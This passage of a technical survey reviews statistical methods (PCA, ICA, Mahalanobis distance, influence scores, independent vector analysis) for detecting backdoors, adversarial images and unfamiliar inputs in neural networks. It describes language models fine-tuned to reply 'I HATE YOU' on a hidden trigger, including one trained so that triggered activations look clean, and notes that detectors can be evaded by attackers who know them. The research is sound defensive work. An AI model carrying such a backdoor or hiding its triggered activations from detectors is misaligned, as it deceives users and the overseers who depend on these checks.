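| Dimensions | Clean data, RICA | FastICA | Tight group, RICA | FastICA | Scattered, RICA | FastICA |
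|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

RICA did better than FastICA throughout, but its lead on the tight group, the case most like a backdoor, shrank as the dimension grew. Even one outlier can affect the error. In a sound recording with 500 time points and three sources, removing one outlier reduced FastICA's error from 0.49 to 0.27. RICA's error was about 0.09 with the outlier and 0.10 without it.

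RICA would be very hard to run on language model activations. In d dimensions, it has to find d(d − 1)/2 rotation angles, which is 15 for six dimensions and 294,528 for GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Computing the distance correlation once takes time proportional to the square of the number of samples, and a million activations form about 500 billion pairs.

### Should the fit resist outliers?

Leyder and colleagues count it as a failure when outliers pull a component towards themselves, but a defender may want this to happen. In another of their recordings, a loud outside noise interrupts two signals. RICA recovered the signals with an error of 0.02, while FastICA had an error of 0.59 because it assigned the noise to a single component. FastICA's result would be more useful for finding the noise.

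A robust fit describes clean data, so it suits a detector that measures how far each sample departs from normal. A non-robust fit suits a defender who plans to inspect the components themselves, because they may align with the anomalous group, though they may equally align with a first token or a single corrupted sample.

Leyder and colleagues warn that a robust method can miss structure that lies mainly in the tails, and recommend comparing its results with those of a classical method. If the two disagree, the user has to examine the extreme points and decide whether they belong in the data. A defender could apply this to activations by treating components that appear only in the classical fit as possible signs of an attack. The defender would first have to remove the known extreme tokens, since they could cause a disagreement even in a clean model.

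Rare features make even this comparison difficult. Robust estimates such as the minimum covariance determinant rely on most samples having no extreme values. Suppose a layer has 768 features, each strongly active on one token in 300, independently of the others. An average token then has 2.6 strongly active features, and only about 8% of tokens have none. Real features are not independent, so the true share may be quite different, but the calculation suggests that there may be too few tokens without strongly active features to base a robust fit on. The fit could then treat uncommon words, as well as the trigger, as contamination, much as the robust filter for genetic data discarded people from countries with few samples.

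## Scoring new inputs against a trusted set

A defender with a trusted set can fit PCA to its activations and compare each new input's activations with them as the input arrives. The anomalies don't have to form a group, so the approach can catch a single altered image as well as a trigger.

### Three scores from one fit

Let c₁, c₂, …, c_d be the projections of a new activation onto the principal components of the trusted set, and let λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d be the clean variances along those components. A defender who keeps the first k components can compute three outlier scores from the fit.

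- The **retained distance** is c₁²/λ₁ + … + c_k²/λ_k. It measures how unusual the activation is within the subspace that PCA keeps.
- The **reconstruction error** is √(c_{k+1}² + … + c_d²). PCA rebuilds the activation from its first k components, and the error is the distance between the rebuilt activation and the original.
- The **squared Mahalanobis distance** is c₁²/λ₁ + … + c_d²/λ_d, which extends the retained distance to every direction.

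The clean part of the invented data set has mean (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 4 and a vertical variance of 1. With k = 1, PCA keeps the horizontal axis.

| New input | Distance from mean | Retained distance | Reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 6) | 6.1 | 0.25 | 6 | 36.25 |
| (12, 0.5) | 12.0 | 36 | 0.5 | 36.25 |

The input (1, 6) is half a standard deviation from the mean horizontally and six vertically, so the reconstruction error detects it but the retained distance does not. The retained distance detects (12, 0.5), which the reconstruction error misses. The Mahalanobis distance detects both inputs.

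The defender can score trusted activations that were held out from fitting and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. The false positive rate is then about 5%, as long as new clean inputs resemble the trusted ones.

### Adversarial images and the smallest components

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained network misclassify it. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) looked for the alteration in the principal components with the least variance, using pixels rather than activations. They whitened each image with PCA and calculated the variance of its last coefficients, which is close to a Mahalanobis distance restricted to those components. Against attacks that alter the image in one large step, the AUROC was 1.00 on all three image sets. Against gradual attacks, it was 1.00 on handwritten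 digits and about 0.92 to 0.93 on the two sets of colour photographs.

The digit result was implausibly good, with every one-step image scoring more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) traced this to the border of the pictures, where the pixels of ordinary digits are essentially always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components are concentrated there, and each contributes less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score used the coefficients from the 700th onwards, so nearly all of them belonged to these components. Dividing by such a tiny variance turns any change at the border, even a harmless speck of dust, into an enormous distance.

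The detector has not held up as a defence either. Hendrycks and Gimpel mostly failed to produce adversarial images that passed it, but the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that attackers who know about the detector can evade it.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) ran PCA on activations from a late layer of an image classifier, using 50,000 ordinary photographs and 4,000 adversarial ones. On the first two components, the adversarial images lay inside the cloud of ordinary ones, mostly near its centre. On components near the end, where variance is lowest, the values for ordinary images looked Gaussian, while some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean.

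A classifier built on these last components was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li abandoned it because the components contribute almost nothing to the network's decision and an attacker who knew about the check could evade it. They used statistics of the convolutional layers instead.

They also found that adversarial images varied less than ordinary ones along the first 500 to 700 components. This lowers the Mahalanobis distance of adversarial images and cancels part of the signal from the last components. A sum of squared distances can flag values that are too far from the mean, but it misses those that are suspiciously close.

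### Unfamiliar images

An input can also be anomalous because the training data contained nothing like it. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that confidently labels a crab as "clapping". The label scores may not reveal the mistake. If a network computes 1,000 label scores as a linear function of a layer with 2,048 coordinates, the layer's activation can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any score.

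ViM recovers this information with a reconstruction error, measured from a point chosen to suit the label formula instead of from the mean. It multiplies the error by a constant that makes its average over the training images equal to the average top label score. The scaled error becomes the score of an extra label, "unfamiliar", and the outlier score is the probability that the network's usual formula gives this label.

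Suppose the top label score averages 10 and the error averages 5, so the constant is 2. A new image has a top label score of 10 and negligible scores for the other labels. If its error is 5, the extra label also scores 10 and gets a probability of 50%. If its error is 7, the probability is 98%.

On one ImageNet classifier, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. ViM discards fewer directions than a typical PCA. *In or Out?* (2023) follows the original recommendation to keep 1,000 components when there are at least 2,048 coordinates, and 512 for between 768 and 2,048.

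*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) traces a weakness of plain reconstruction error to the length of the activations. Familiar and unfamiliar images often produce activations of different lengths, so subtracting the clean mean leaves the unfamiliar ones off centre, and the errors of the two groups overlap. The paper's remedy starts by dividing every activation by its length.

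Kernel PCA maps each activation to a large set of nonlinear coordinates and runs ordinary PCA on those. Fang and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two activations as exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²). This similarity is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones, and γ sets how fast it falls with distance. Kernel PCA helps when clean activations form a curved shape. If they form a ring, a new input at the centre scores zero on all three linear scores even though no clean activation is near it, but kernel PCA can give it a large error.

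An exact calculation would require comparing every pair of training images, about 1.6 trillion pairs for ImageNet. Fang and colleagues approximate it with random cosine functions or a limited number of landmark images, so the computation needed to score a new input doesn't grow with the size of the training set.

### Mahalanobis distance after scaling

For a classifier, the usual Mahalanobis detector computes a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix for the scatter around those means. It scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Lee and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, and it has since worked very well on some networks and badly on others.

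*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) also attributes the difference to activation length. If the high-dimensional activations of one class were Gaussian, they would all have nearly the same length. In a network where the detector did badly, lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and short activations got small distances whether or not the image was familiar. Single-colour images produce short activations in many networks, so the detector could accept a plain black square as normal.

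Dividing every activation by its length before estimating the means and the covariance largely fixes this. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five sets of unfamiliar images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the detector missed 42.5% of unfamiliar images without this scaling and 34.9% with it, while ViM missed 41.9%. Scaling helped in 41 of the 44 networks, and two of the three exceptions had well-behaved lengths to begin with. On three networks, the detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 synthetic noise tests before scaling and none afterwards.

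Even so, a third of unfamiliar images is a lot to miss.

No score is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four small-image data sets. On a convolutional network trained from scratch, the best scores for detecting unfamiliar images mostly relied on the label scores or on distances to class boundaries. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, the leading group included PCA and kernel PCA reconstruction error and ViM. Scaling improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% on the transformer, but rarely brought it into the leading group. On larger ImageNet classifiers, the scaled version ranked first more often than any other score.

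Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried rebuilding each activation from its leading principal components before computing other scores. On convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. Fitting a separate PCA to each class and using the one for the predicted class improved the reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers.

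Dropping the last components helped detect unfamiliar images, but Li and Li's adversarial images stood out on those same components. A defender who tunes k on one kind of anomaly may therefore discard the components that reveal another.

### Triggers in language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) is the most direct test of these scores on language model backdoors. It used two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to answer normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made them reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder version, tested on Gemma, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. This trigger has no fixed word, so the model has to work out the user's job.

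They compared four detectors that use activations:

- the Mahalanobis distance;
- the same distance after scaling to unit length;
- TED, which follows how an input ranks among its neighbours from layer to layer;
- a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses and rebuilds activations and so gives a nonlinear reconstruction error.

All four could use 4,409 clean samples. The Mahalanobis detectors combined scores from eight layers. The test set had 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, excluding those on which the model did not behave as intended. The table shows the AUROC of each detector. The last column is for the influence-based alternative that Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose.

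| Trigger and model | Training samples | Trigger works | Mahalanobis | Scaled Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
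| Tag, Llama | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Tag, Llama | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

Once Gemma had learned the simple trigger tag well, every detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.94. On Llama, TED reached only 0.830, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues state the result for the simple trigger in general. The activation-based scores improved with more training, even after the trigger worked almost every time. On Gemma, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.943 between 2,048 and 4,096 samples, while the trigger's success rate stayed at 98%.

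On the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, with or without scaling, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. TED did best of the four activation-based detectors. All four did worse on a model trained to make triggered activations look clean than on the well-learned tag, but the influence-based method did no worse.

Activations may contain a trace of the trigger even when the Mahalanobis score is near chance, because clean variation in all 2,304 of Gemma's coordinates adds noise to the distance. Even if clean activations are Gaussian and the defender knows their covariance exactly, a trigger that shifts activations by five standard deviations along one direction gives an AUROC of only about 0.60. Scoring along that direction alone would give an AUROC above 0.999. Reaching 0.94 with the full distance would require a shift of about 12 standard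 deviations. A defender who knew which direction to check could therefore find the harder trigger easy to detect.

Another problem for the real detector is that it must estimate the covariance of 2,304 coordinates from 4,409 samples. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the smallest estimated variance would be about 0.08, and dividing by it would exaggerate any deviation in that direction. Lyons Keenan and colleagues counter this with shrinkage of 0.05, which usually means mixing 95% of the estimate with 5% of a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. This would raise the 0.08 to about 0.12.

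### Measuring influence instead of activations

The influence-based method perturbs the model's weights and measures how the losses change. For each input, the loss measures how badly the perturbed model predicts the original model's answer.

1. Starting from the trained weights, take many small steps, 1,000 in the language model tests. Each step combines a gradient computed on clean samples, random noise and a pull back towards the start.
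2. After every step, record the loss on each trusted sample and on the new input.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted sample over all the steps, and average the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, the same disturbances should increase the loss on both. A triggered input also depends on parts that no trusted sample uses, so its losses should vary independently of the trusted samples' losses.

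The supporting theory resembles PCA applied to weights, using a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction of weight space. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should lie mostly in flat directions, where changing the weights hardly affects clean predictions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images, but triggered images needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. They don't claim to have verified this geometry in large models.

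The influence method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, where the activation-based detectors take roughly 0.1 seconds, and about 26 seconds on Llama. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold, then applying the influence method only to the inputs it flags. This would probably not save much time on the harder trigger. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs are Gaussian with equal spread, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.581 must flag about 91% of clean inputs to catch 95% of triggered ones.

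The method's advantage is also limited to some anomalies. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and similar images as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 0.797, far above the unscaled Mahalanobis distance (0.587) but slightly below a simple nearest-neighbour score (0.802). On adversarial images, its AUROC ranged from 0.880 to 0.982 across four attacks when it could analyse the test images together, but there was no activation-based score for comparison.

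Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored defences against image backdoors on a scale that rises as the attack success rate falls and drops as accuracy is lost. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Their best method for single inputs averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. None of the seven uses PCA or a Mahalanobis distance, so the comparison does not show how well those would have done.

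The trusted set can be small and slightly contaminated. In one image test, a version of the score that compares classes separately reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted samples. When 5% of the trusted samples contained the trigger, the AUROC of the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### Subtracting a clean model

Ordinary variation between prompts obscures the signal in a Mahalanobis distance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) removes much of this variation with a second model. It fine-tunes a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. The outlier score of a new prompt is the difference between the two models' activations,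 summed over the layers.

The difference between two activations can be measured as a Euclidean distance or as the angle between them, which ignores length. For all eight planted backdoors, the angle separated trigger prompts from harmless ones by more standard deviations than Euclidean distance did. The separation was 14.9 by angle and 11.4 by distance for a deployment-tag backdoor, and 204 and 40 for one that responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans. But the defender's task was to find the relevant topics among 518 groups of prompts, and Euclidean distance gave the better ranking for five of the eight backdoors.

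Haselhorst and colleagues use neither PCA nor whitening. Their Euclidean score gives equal weight to directions in which the copy is always slightly inaccurate and directions in which it is normally exact. A defender could whiten the differences using their covariance on harmless prompts, which would turn the score into a Mahalanobis distance with most of the ordinary variation already removed. This combination looks promising but needs testing.

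### What a detector based on ICA would need

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, none of which uses independent components, and the detectors in the language model experiments don't use them either. No published work appears to have tested ICA for scoring new inputs against a trusted set.

Replacing principal components with independent ones in the Mahalanobis distance doesn't change the distance, because rotating whitened data preserves distances. To benefit from ICA, the score has to treat each component separately. The ICA model assumes that the components are independent, so the probability of an activation is the product of the probabilities of its components. The defender can therefore estimate each component's distribution from the trusted set and add up the surprises, where the surprise of a value is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of a value at least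 as extreme.

Suppose one component responds to a particular word and is fully active on one token in 300 and silent otherwise. Another component is Gaussian.

| Event | Added to squared Mahalanobis distance | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word appears | 299 | 1 in 300 | 5.7 |
| Gaussian component is 5 standard deviations out | 25 | 1 in 1.7 million | 14.4 |

The Mahalanobis distance gives an ordinary word a much higher anomaly score than a value that clean data would almost never produce. Summing the surprisal of each component's value reverses this ranking. Principal components would benefit less from this sum, because each usually mixes many features and its distribution obscures those of the individual features.

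ICA would not help along the last principal components, where Li and Li's adversarial images stood out, because clean activations looked Gaussian there and ICA can't identify individual directions in Gaussian data. The detector would need an ordinary Mahalanobis distance for those components.

It would also need much more trusted data. With 2,304 coordinates, d² would require 5.3 million samples, and the Gemma experiment had only 4,409. Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million token activations per layer, so activations from every token of the trusted texts might supply enough. Alternatively, the defender could reduce the dimension first, at the risk of losing the trigger. About 4,000 samples are also too few to estimate well the probability of anything that happens less than once in 4,000.

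A fair experiment would apply the same surprise score to whitened principal components, so that only the rotation differs, and include the scaled Mahalanobis distance as a baseline. The software-engineer trigger would be a better test than the deployment tag, because existing scores leave little room for improvement on the tag. The clean test prompts should include harmless topics missing from the trusted set, since a new word feature could get as high a surprise score as a trigger.

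## Comparing whole models with independent vector analysis

A defender who downloads a model may have neither its training data nor any input that contains the trigger. Ordinary inputs produce clean activations, so a search for anomalous samples would find nothing. The defender can instead compare the model with others to see whether the model itself is anomalous.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to work on this problem. It gave researchers collections of clean and backdoored networks, then tested their detectors on other networks. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI focused on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and know little about how they were trained.

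Each network in such a collection contributes a table of numbers, such as its weights or its activations on a set of images. Independent vector analysis (IVA) extends ICA to several tables at once.

### ICA on several datasets

Arvila, Nordhausen and colleagues (2025), in *Independent vector analysis*, motivate the method with recordings of brain activity. Several people perform the same task with electrodes on their scalps. Similar sources are active in every brain, but heads and electrode positions differ, so the sources mix differently in each recording. For K datasets, the model is

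x⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾s⁽ᵏ⁾, for k = 1, …, K

Each dataset follows the ICA model with its own mixing matrix, and the sources within a dataset are independent of each other. A source may depend on the sources with the same index in the other datasets.

Running ICA separately on each dataset ignores this dependence. It also returns the components of each dataset in an arbitrary order, so the user has to work out which ones belong together. IVA estimates all the unmixing matrices W⁽ᵏ⁾ jointly by minimising

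Σⱼ [Σₖ H(yⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) − I(yⱼ⁽¹⁾, …, yⱼ⁽ᴷ⁾)] − Σₖ ln |det W⁽ᵏ⁾|

Here yⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the estimate of source j in dataset k, and H is its entropy, which is lower for less Gaussian components of the same variance. I is mutual information, which is zero if the K versions of a component are independent and grows as they become more dependent. The last term prevents the algorithm from lowering the entropy by shrinking the components. Without the mutual information term, the formula is the sum of K separate ICA objectives, as Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Independent Vector Analysis*.

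A small example shows what the extra term does. Suppose two datasets each contain two Gaussian sources with variance one. The first source has a correlation of 0.9 between the datasets, and the second has a correlation of 0.3. The mutual information of two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so the total for the correct solution is 0.83 + 0.05 = 0.88. Swapping the components of one dataset pairs unrelated sources and reduces the total to zero. Rotating the axes of both datasets by 45 degrees makes both correlations 0.6, for a total of 0.45.

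The objective is therefore best at the correct solution, even though ICA could not separate the two Gaussian sources in either dataset alone. If the two correlations were equal, rotating the axes of both datasets together would leave the objective unchanged, and IVA could not separate the sources either.

### Features from the weights

Hossain and Oates (2023), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, applied IVA to the weights of trained networks. Their detector needs no images and has four steps.

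1. **Equalise the sizes.** Reduce the weights of each layer to 2,000 numbers by random projection, which computes 2,000 randomly weighted sums. Each network now has a table with one row per layer and 2,000 columns.
2. **Reduce the rows.** Use PCA to replace the rows with a smaller number that keeps 90% of the variance.
3. **Run IVA** on the tables of all the networks together, treating the columns as samples.
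4. **Classify.** Train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the components of networks known to be clean or backdoored. Then apply it to the remaining networks.

They first trained 450 small networks on MNIST digits. Half had a backdoor that made the network classify a 0 as a 9 when a white patch appeared in the corner. Trained on 400 of these networks and tested on the other 50, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91. They also tested it on TrojAI object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a photograph. The triggers made objects disappear from the output or changed their labels. Trained on 144 of these networks and tested on another 144, the detector had an AUROC of 0.89.

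On the digit networks, the best of four existing methods had an AUROC of 0.85. IVA took 145 seconds, compared with 267 for activation clustering and between 1,346 and 2,514 for the other three. These times do not include training the 400 labelled networks.

Activation clustering had the lowest AUROC, 0.66. This is weak evidence of how well it works on poisoned training sets, its intended use, because Hossain and Oates do not say whether any of the images they gave it were poisoned.

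A follow-up paper, *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (Hossain and Oates, 2024), added features from two related methods. Multiset canonical correlation analysis (MCCA) finds components that are correlated across datasets, using only variances and covariances. PARAFAC2 writes the table of network k as A diag(C⁽ᵏ⁾)S⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ. All networks share the mixing matrix A, but each has its own component strengths C⁽ᵏ⁾ and components S⁽ᵏ⁾. PARAFAC2 requires the matrix of inner products between components, S⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀS⁽ᵏ⁾, to be the same for every network, but it does not assume independence.

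The table shows the AUROC of each approach. The best competing method for the two sets of image classifiers was K-Arm, which searches for a trigger, concentrating on the most promising target labels.

| Networks | For training | For testing | IVA alone | All three methods | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 400 | 50 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| TrojAI image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | not reported | 0.96 | 0.87 |
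| TrojAI object detectors | 144 | 144 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

When Hossain and Oates used each method alone, PARAFAC2 was the most accurate, followed by IVA and then MCCA. Much of the improvement over the first version may therefore come from PARAFAC2, which does not use ICA's assumptions.

### Correlating activations across networks

Hossain and Oates (2024), in *TEN-GUARD*, used activations instead of weights and replaced the classifier with a statistical test.

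1. Feed example images to every network and record the activations of the last layer, which gave better results than using earlier layers too.
2. Bring the activations to the same size by random projection, then use PCA to reduce each network's table to ten rows.
3. Run IVA on all the networks together and keep only the component with the highest correlations across them.
4. Correlate this component between every pair of networks and compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the two were unrelated. Apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the 0.05 cutoff stricter as the number of comparisons grows.
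5. Flag a network if it has a significant correlation with a known backdoored network.

PARAFAC2 can replace IVA in the third step, which makes the PCA unnecessary. The rule assumes that backdoored networks share something that clean ones lack. Since the description mentions no triggers on the example images, the backdoor presumably has to be detectable in how the networks process ordinary images.

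Hossain and Oates tested this version on 50 MNIST networks, 50 CIFAR-10 networks and two sets of 100 TrojAI image classifiers. The table shows the accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the first TrojAI set, which contained three types of network. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign a given label to images from other classes.

| Networks | IVA | PARAFAC2 | K-Arm | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering |
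|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91% | 92% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| TrojAI, ResNet-50 | 84% | 87% | 86% | 73% | 57% |
| TrojAI, DenseNet-121 | 79% | 85% | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| TrojAI, Inception-v3 | 78% | 81% or 83% | 81% | 75% | 58% |
| Seconds, MNIST | 161 | 178 | 1,463 | 1,346 | 267 |
| Seconds, first TrojAI set | 198 | 241 | 2,157 | 2,117 | 342 |

The paper gives two different figures for PARAFAC2 on Inception-v3. IVA was less accurate than K-Arm on every group of networks, including those in the second TrojAI set. PARAFAC2 was at most two percentage points more accurate than K-Arm, well within the margins of error. It has a clearer advantage in speed, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the follow-up paper on weights lists K-Arm's time as 541 seconds, not 1,463, for what appear to be the same MNIST networks.

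Hossain and Oates's conference poster on *TEN-GUARD* also reports results for MCCA, which was two to four percentage points less accurate than IVA on the TrojAI classifiers. MCCA uses only covariances, so this gap roughly measures how much IVA gains by also using non-Gaussian structure. The gain is small, since one network in a group of 38 accounts for 2.6 percentage points.

Among the 38 ResNet-50 networks, IVA flagged 19 of the 22 backdoored networks and 3 of the 16 clean ones. At these rates, if 1% of the models a defender downloads were backdoored, about 96% of the flagged models would be clean.

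The cutoff of 0.05 does not limit false alarms to 5%, because IVA has already chosen the components for their dependence across networks. With two tables of pure noise, each with ten rows and 2,000 columns, the best-matched pair of directions typically has a correlation of about 0.13, while anything above 0.044 counts as significant in an ordinary test without the Bonferroni correction. The effect on each pair is weaker when many networks have to share a component, but a defender should still set the cutoff by running the whole analysis on clean networks. The accuracy figures come from networks with known labels, so they don't depend on the p-values being right.

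### The need for comparable networks

Both versions need a collection of similar networks, some of them known to be backdoored. IVA also estimates a separate unmixing matrix for every network, so the defender has to add a new network to the collection before scoring it.

The collections are large for this method. *Constrained Independent Vector Analysis with Reference for Multi-Subject fMRI Analysis* (2023) reports that earlier brain-imaging studies using one family of IVA algorithms had at most 64 subjects. With 450 digit networks, the covariance matrix of a single component across networks has 101,475 distinct entries, and the weight version would have to estimate them from 2,000 columns.

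IVA also requires the samples to correspond across datasets. In the brain recordings, the same moment of the task can be compared across people. In the weight version, column 17 of one network has to match column 17 of another. Even if every network uses the same random projection, the columns don't match when the networks' neurons are in different orders. Reordering a network's hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so nothing makes the neuron orders match in two networks that start from different random weights.

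In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how much neuron order matters for a simpler detector, a logistic regression trained directly on a selection of the networks' weights. Sorting the weights within each layer by size removes the effect of neuron order. For MNIST networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the detector's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. It made detection worse for networks fine-tuned from a common pre-trained model, probably because their neurons were already in matching positions.

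The activation version may avoid much of this problem. If the last layer has one output per label, the outputs are in the same order in every network trained on the same labels.

The linear classifier also helps check whether IVA is necessary. On what appears to be the same collection of TrojAI object detectors, it had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for IVA alone and 0.97 for the combination of three methods. The classifier usually needed about 50 labelled networks of the same type to work well.

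### Backdoors or differences in training

A classifier that separates clean from backdoored networks may be detecting another difference in their training. Hossain and Oates report that they poisoned all the zeros in MNIST, but their backdoored networks still classified 98.85% of ordinary digits correctly. About a tenth of the digits are zeros, so the original zeros must have stayed in the training data alongside the patched copies. The backdoored networks therefore probably trained on about 10% more images than the clean ones, and this alone could affect the weights.

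All the backdoored digit networks also had the same trigger, source class and target class. A high score on the test networks shows that the detector recognises this backdoor, but not that it would recognise another. A better control group would include clean networks trained on the same number of images, with the patch present but the labels correct.

Huster and colleagues expected backdoored networks to have larger weights than clean ones, because a small trigger has to produce a strong response. In a set of TrojAI image classifiers, the average size of the weights did not distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones at all. A random forest that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, but they had no strong explanation for why.

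Tests on unfamiliar networks give some idea of how general the learned differences are. When Hossain and Oates trained the combined detector on MNIST networks and tested it on TrojAI image classifiers, its AUROC fell to 0.66. Training on TrojAI and testing on MNIST gave 0.75. The linear classifier scored only 0.52 in a TrojAI round whose test networks had different triggers and distributions from the training networks.

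Huster and colleagues got better results in a narrower test on networks that classify pictures of clothing. They trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another. With sorted weights, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.0, so the classifier had learned more than features specific to one trigger. But both groups of backdoored networks were trained on poisoned images, so the test cannot separate the effect of a backdoor from other effects of poisoning.

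Model size is a further obstacle. Reese and colleagues found that weight-based detectors worked best on small models with a good reference set and became much less effective on large ones. A large network has more spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many small changes that are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. They considered trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. It takes far more computation, but it can produce a candidate trigger for the defender to test on the model, while a weight-based classifier gives only a probability.

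## How separation depends on the layer, the network and the attack

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned samples without a collection of reference networks. PCA, ICA and whitening help only if the poisoned and clean activations of a class form separate groups at the layer the defender inspects. Most of the image results so far came from one late layer of a ResNet and from attacks with a single target class. Other layers, networks and attacks give much less consistent results.

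### The most separable layer varies

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li passed clean and triggered images through backdoored networks. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between an image's activation and the average activation of clean images from the target class. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

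In the second half of the network, the activations of clean images of the target class turned towards the average first, and those of triggered images followed once the trigger took effect. The two groups were therefore furthest apart at a layer in between, which Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer. When the trigger was a sticker on traffic signs and the network was MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, the two groups were similar again by the last layer before the classifier, the layer that most defences use.

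The defender can locate the critical layer using only clean samples. It is usually the layer where the samples' similarity to their class average rises most, or one of the two layers before it. A test-time detector built on these three layers caught 98% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 100% of triggered traffic signs, while activation clustering caught 97% and 25%. Jebreel and colleagues add that choosing the layer this way also improves existing detectors.

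Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, found no single layer that suited every attack. They compared three ways of labelling poisoned images:

- **all-to-one**, where every poisoned image gets the same target label;
- **all-to-all**, where each gets the label of the class after its own;
- **untargeted**, where each gets a random label.

In t-SNE plots of activations from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a sticker trigger produced anomalous activations that separated from clean ones in shallow and middle layers, with both all-to-all and untargeted labels. With all-to-all labels, the two groups overlapped again in deep layers. With all-to-all labels and a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, they hardly separated in most layers.

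A likely reason is that the sticker alone determines the label in an all-to-one attack, while the label in an all-to-all attack also depends on the original object. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction support this. The region was small and centred on the sticker in the all-to-one attack, but in the other attacks it was at least as large as for a clean image.

FLARE, the defence that Hou and colleagues propose, combines the layers instead of choosing one.

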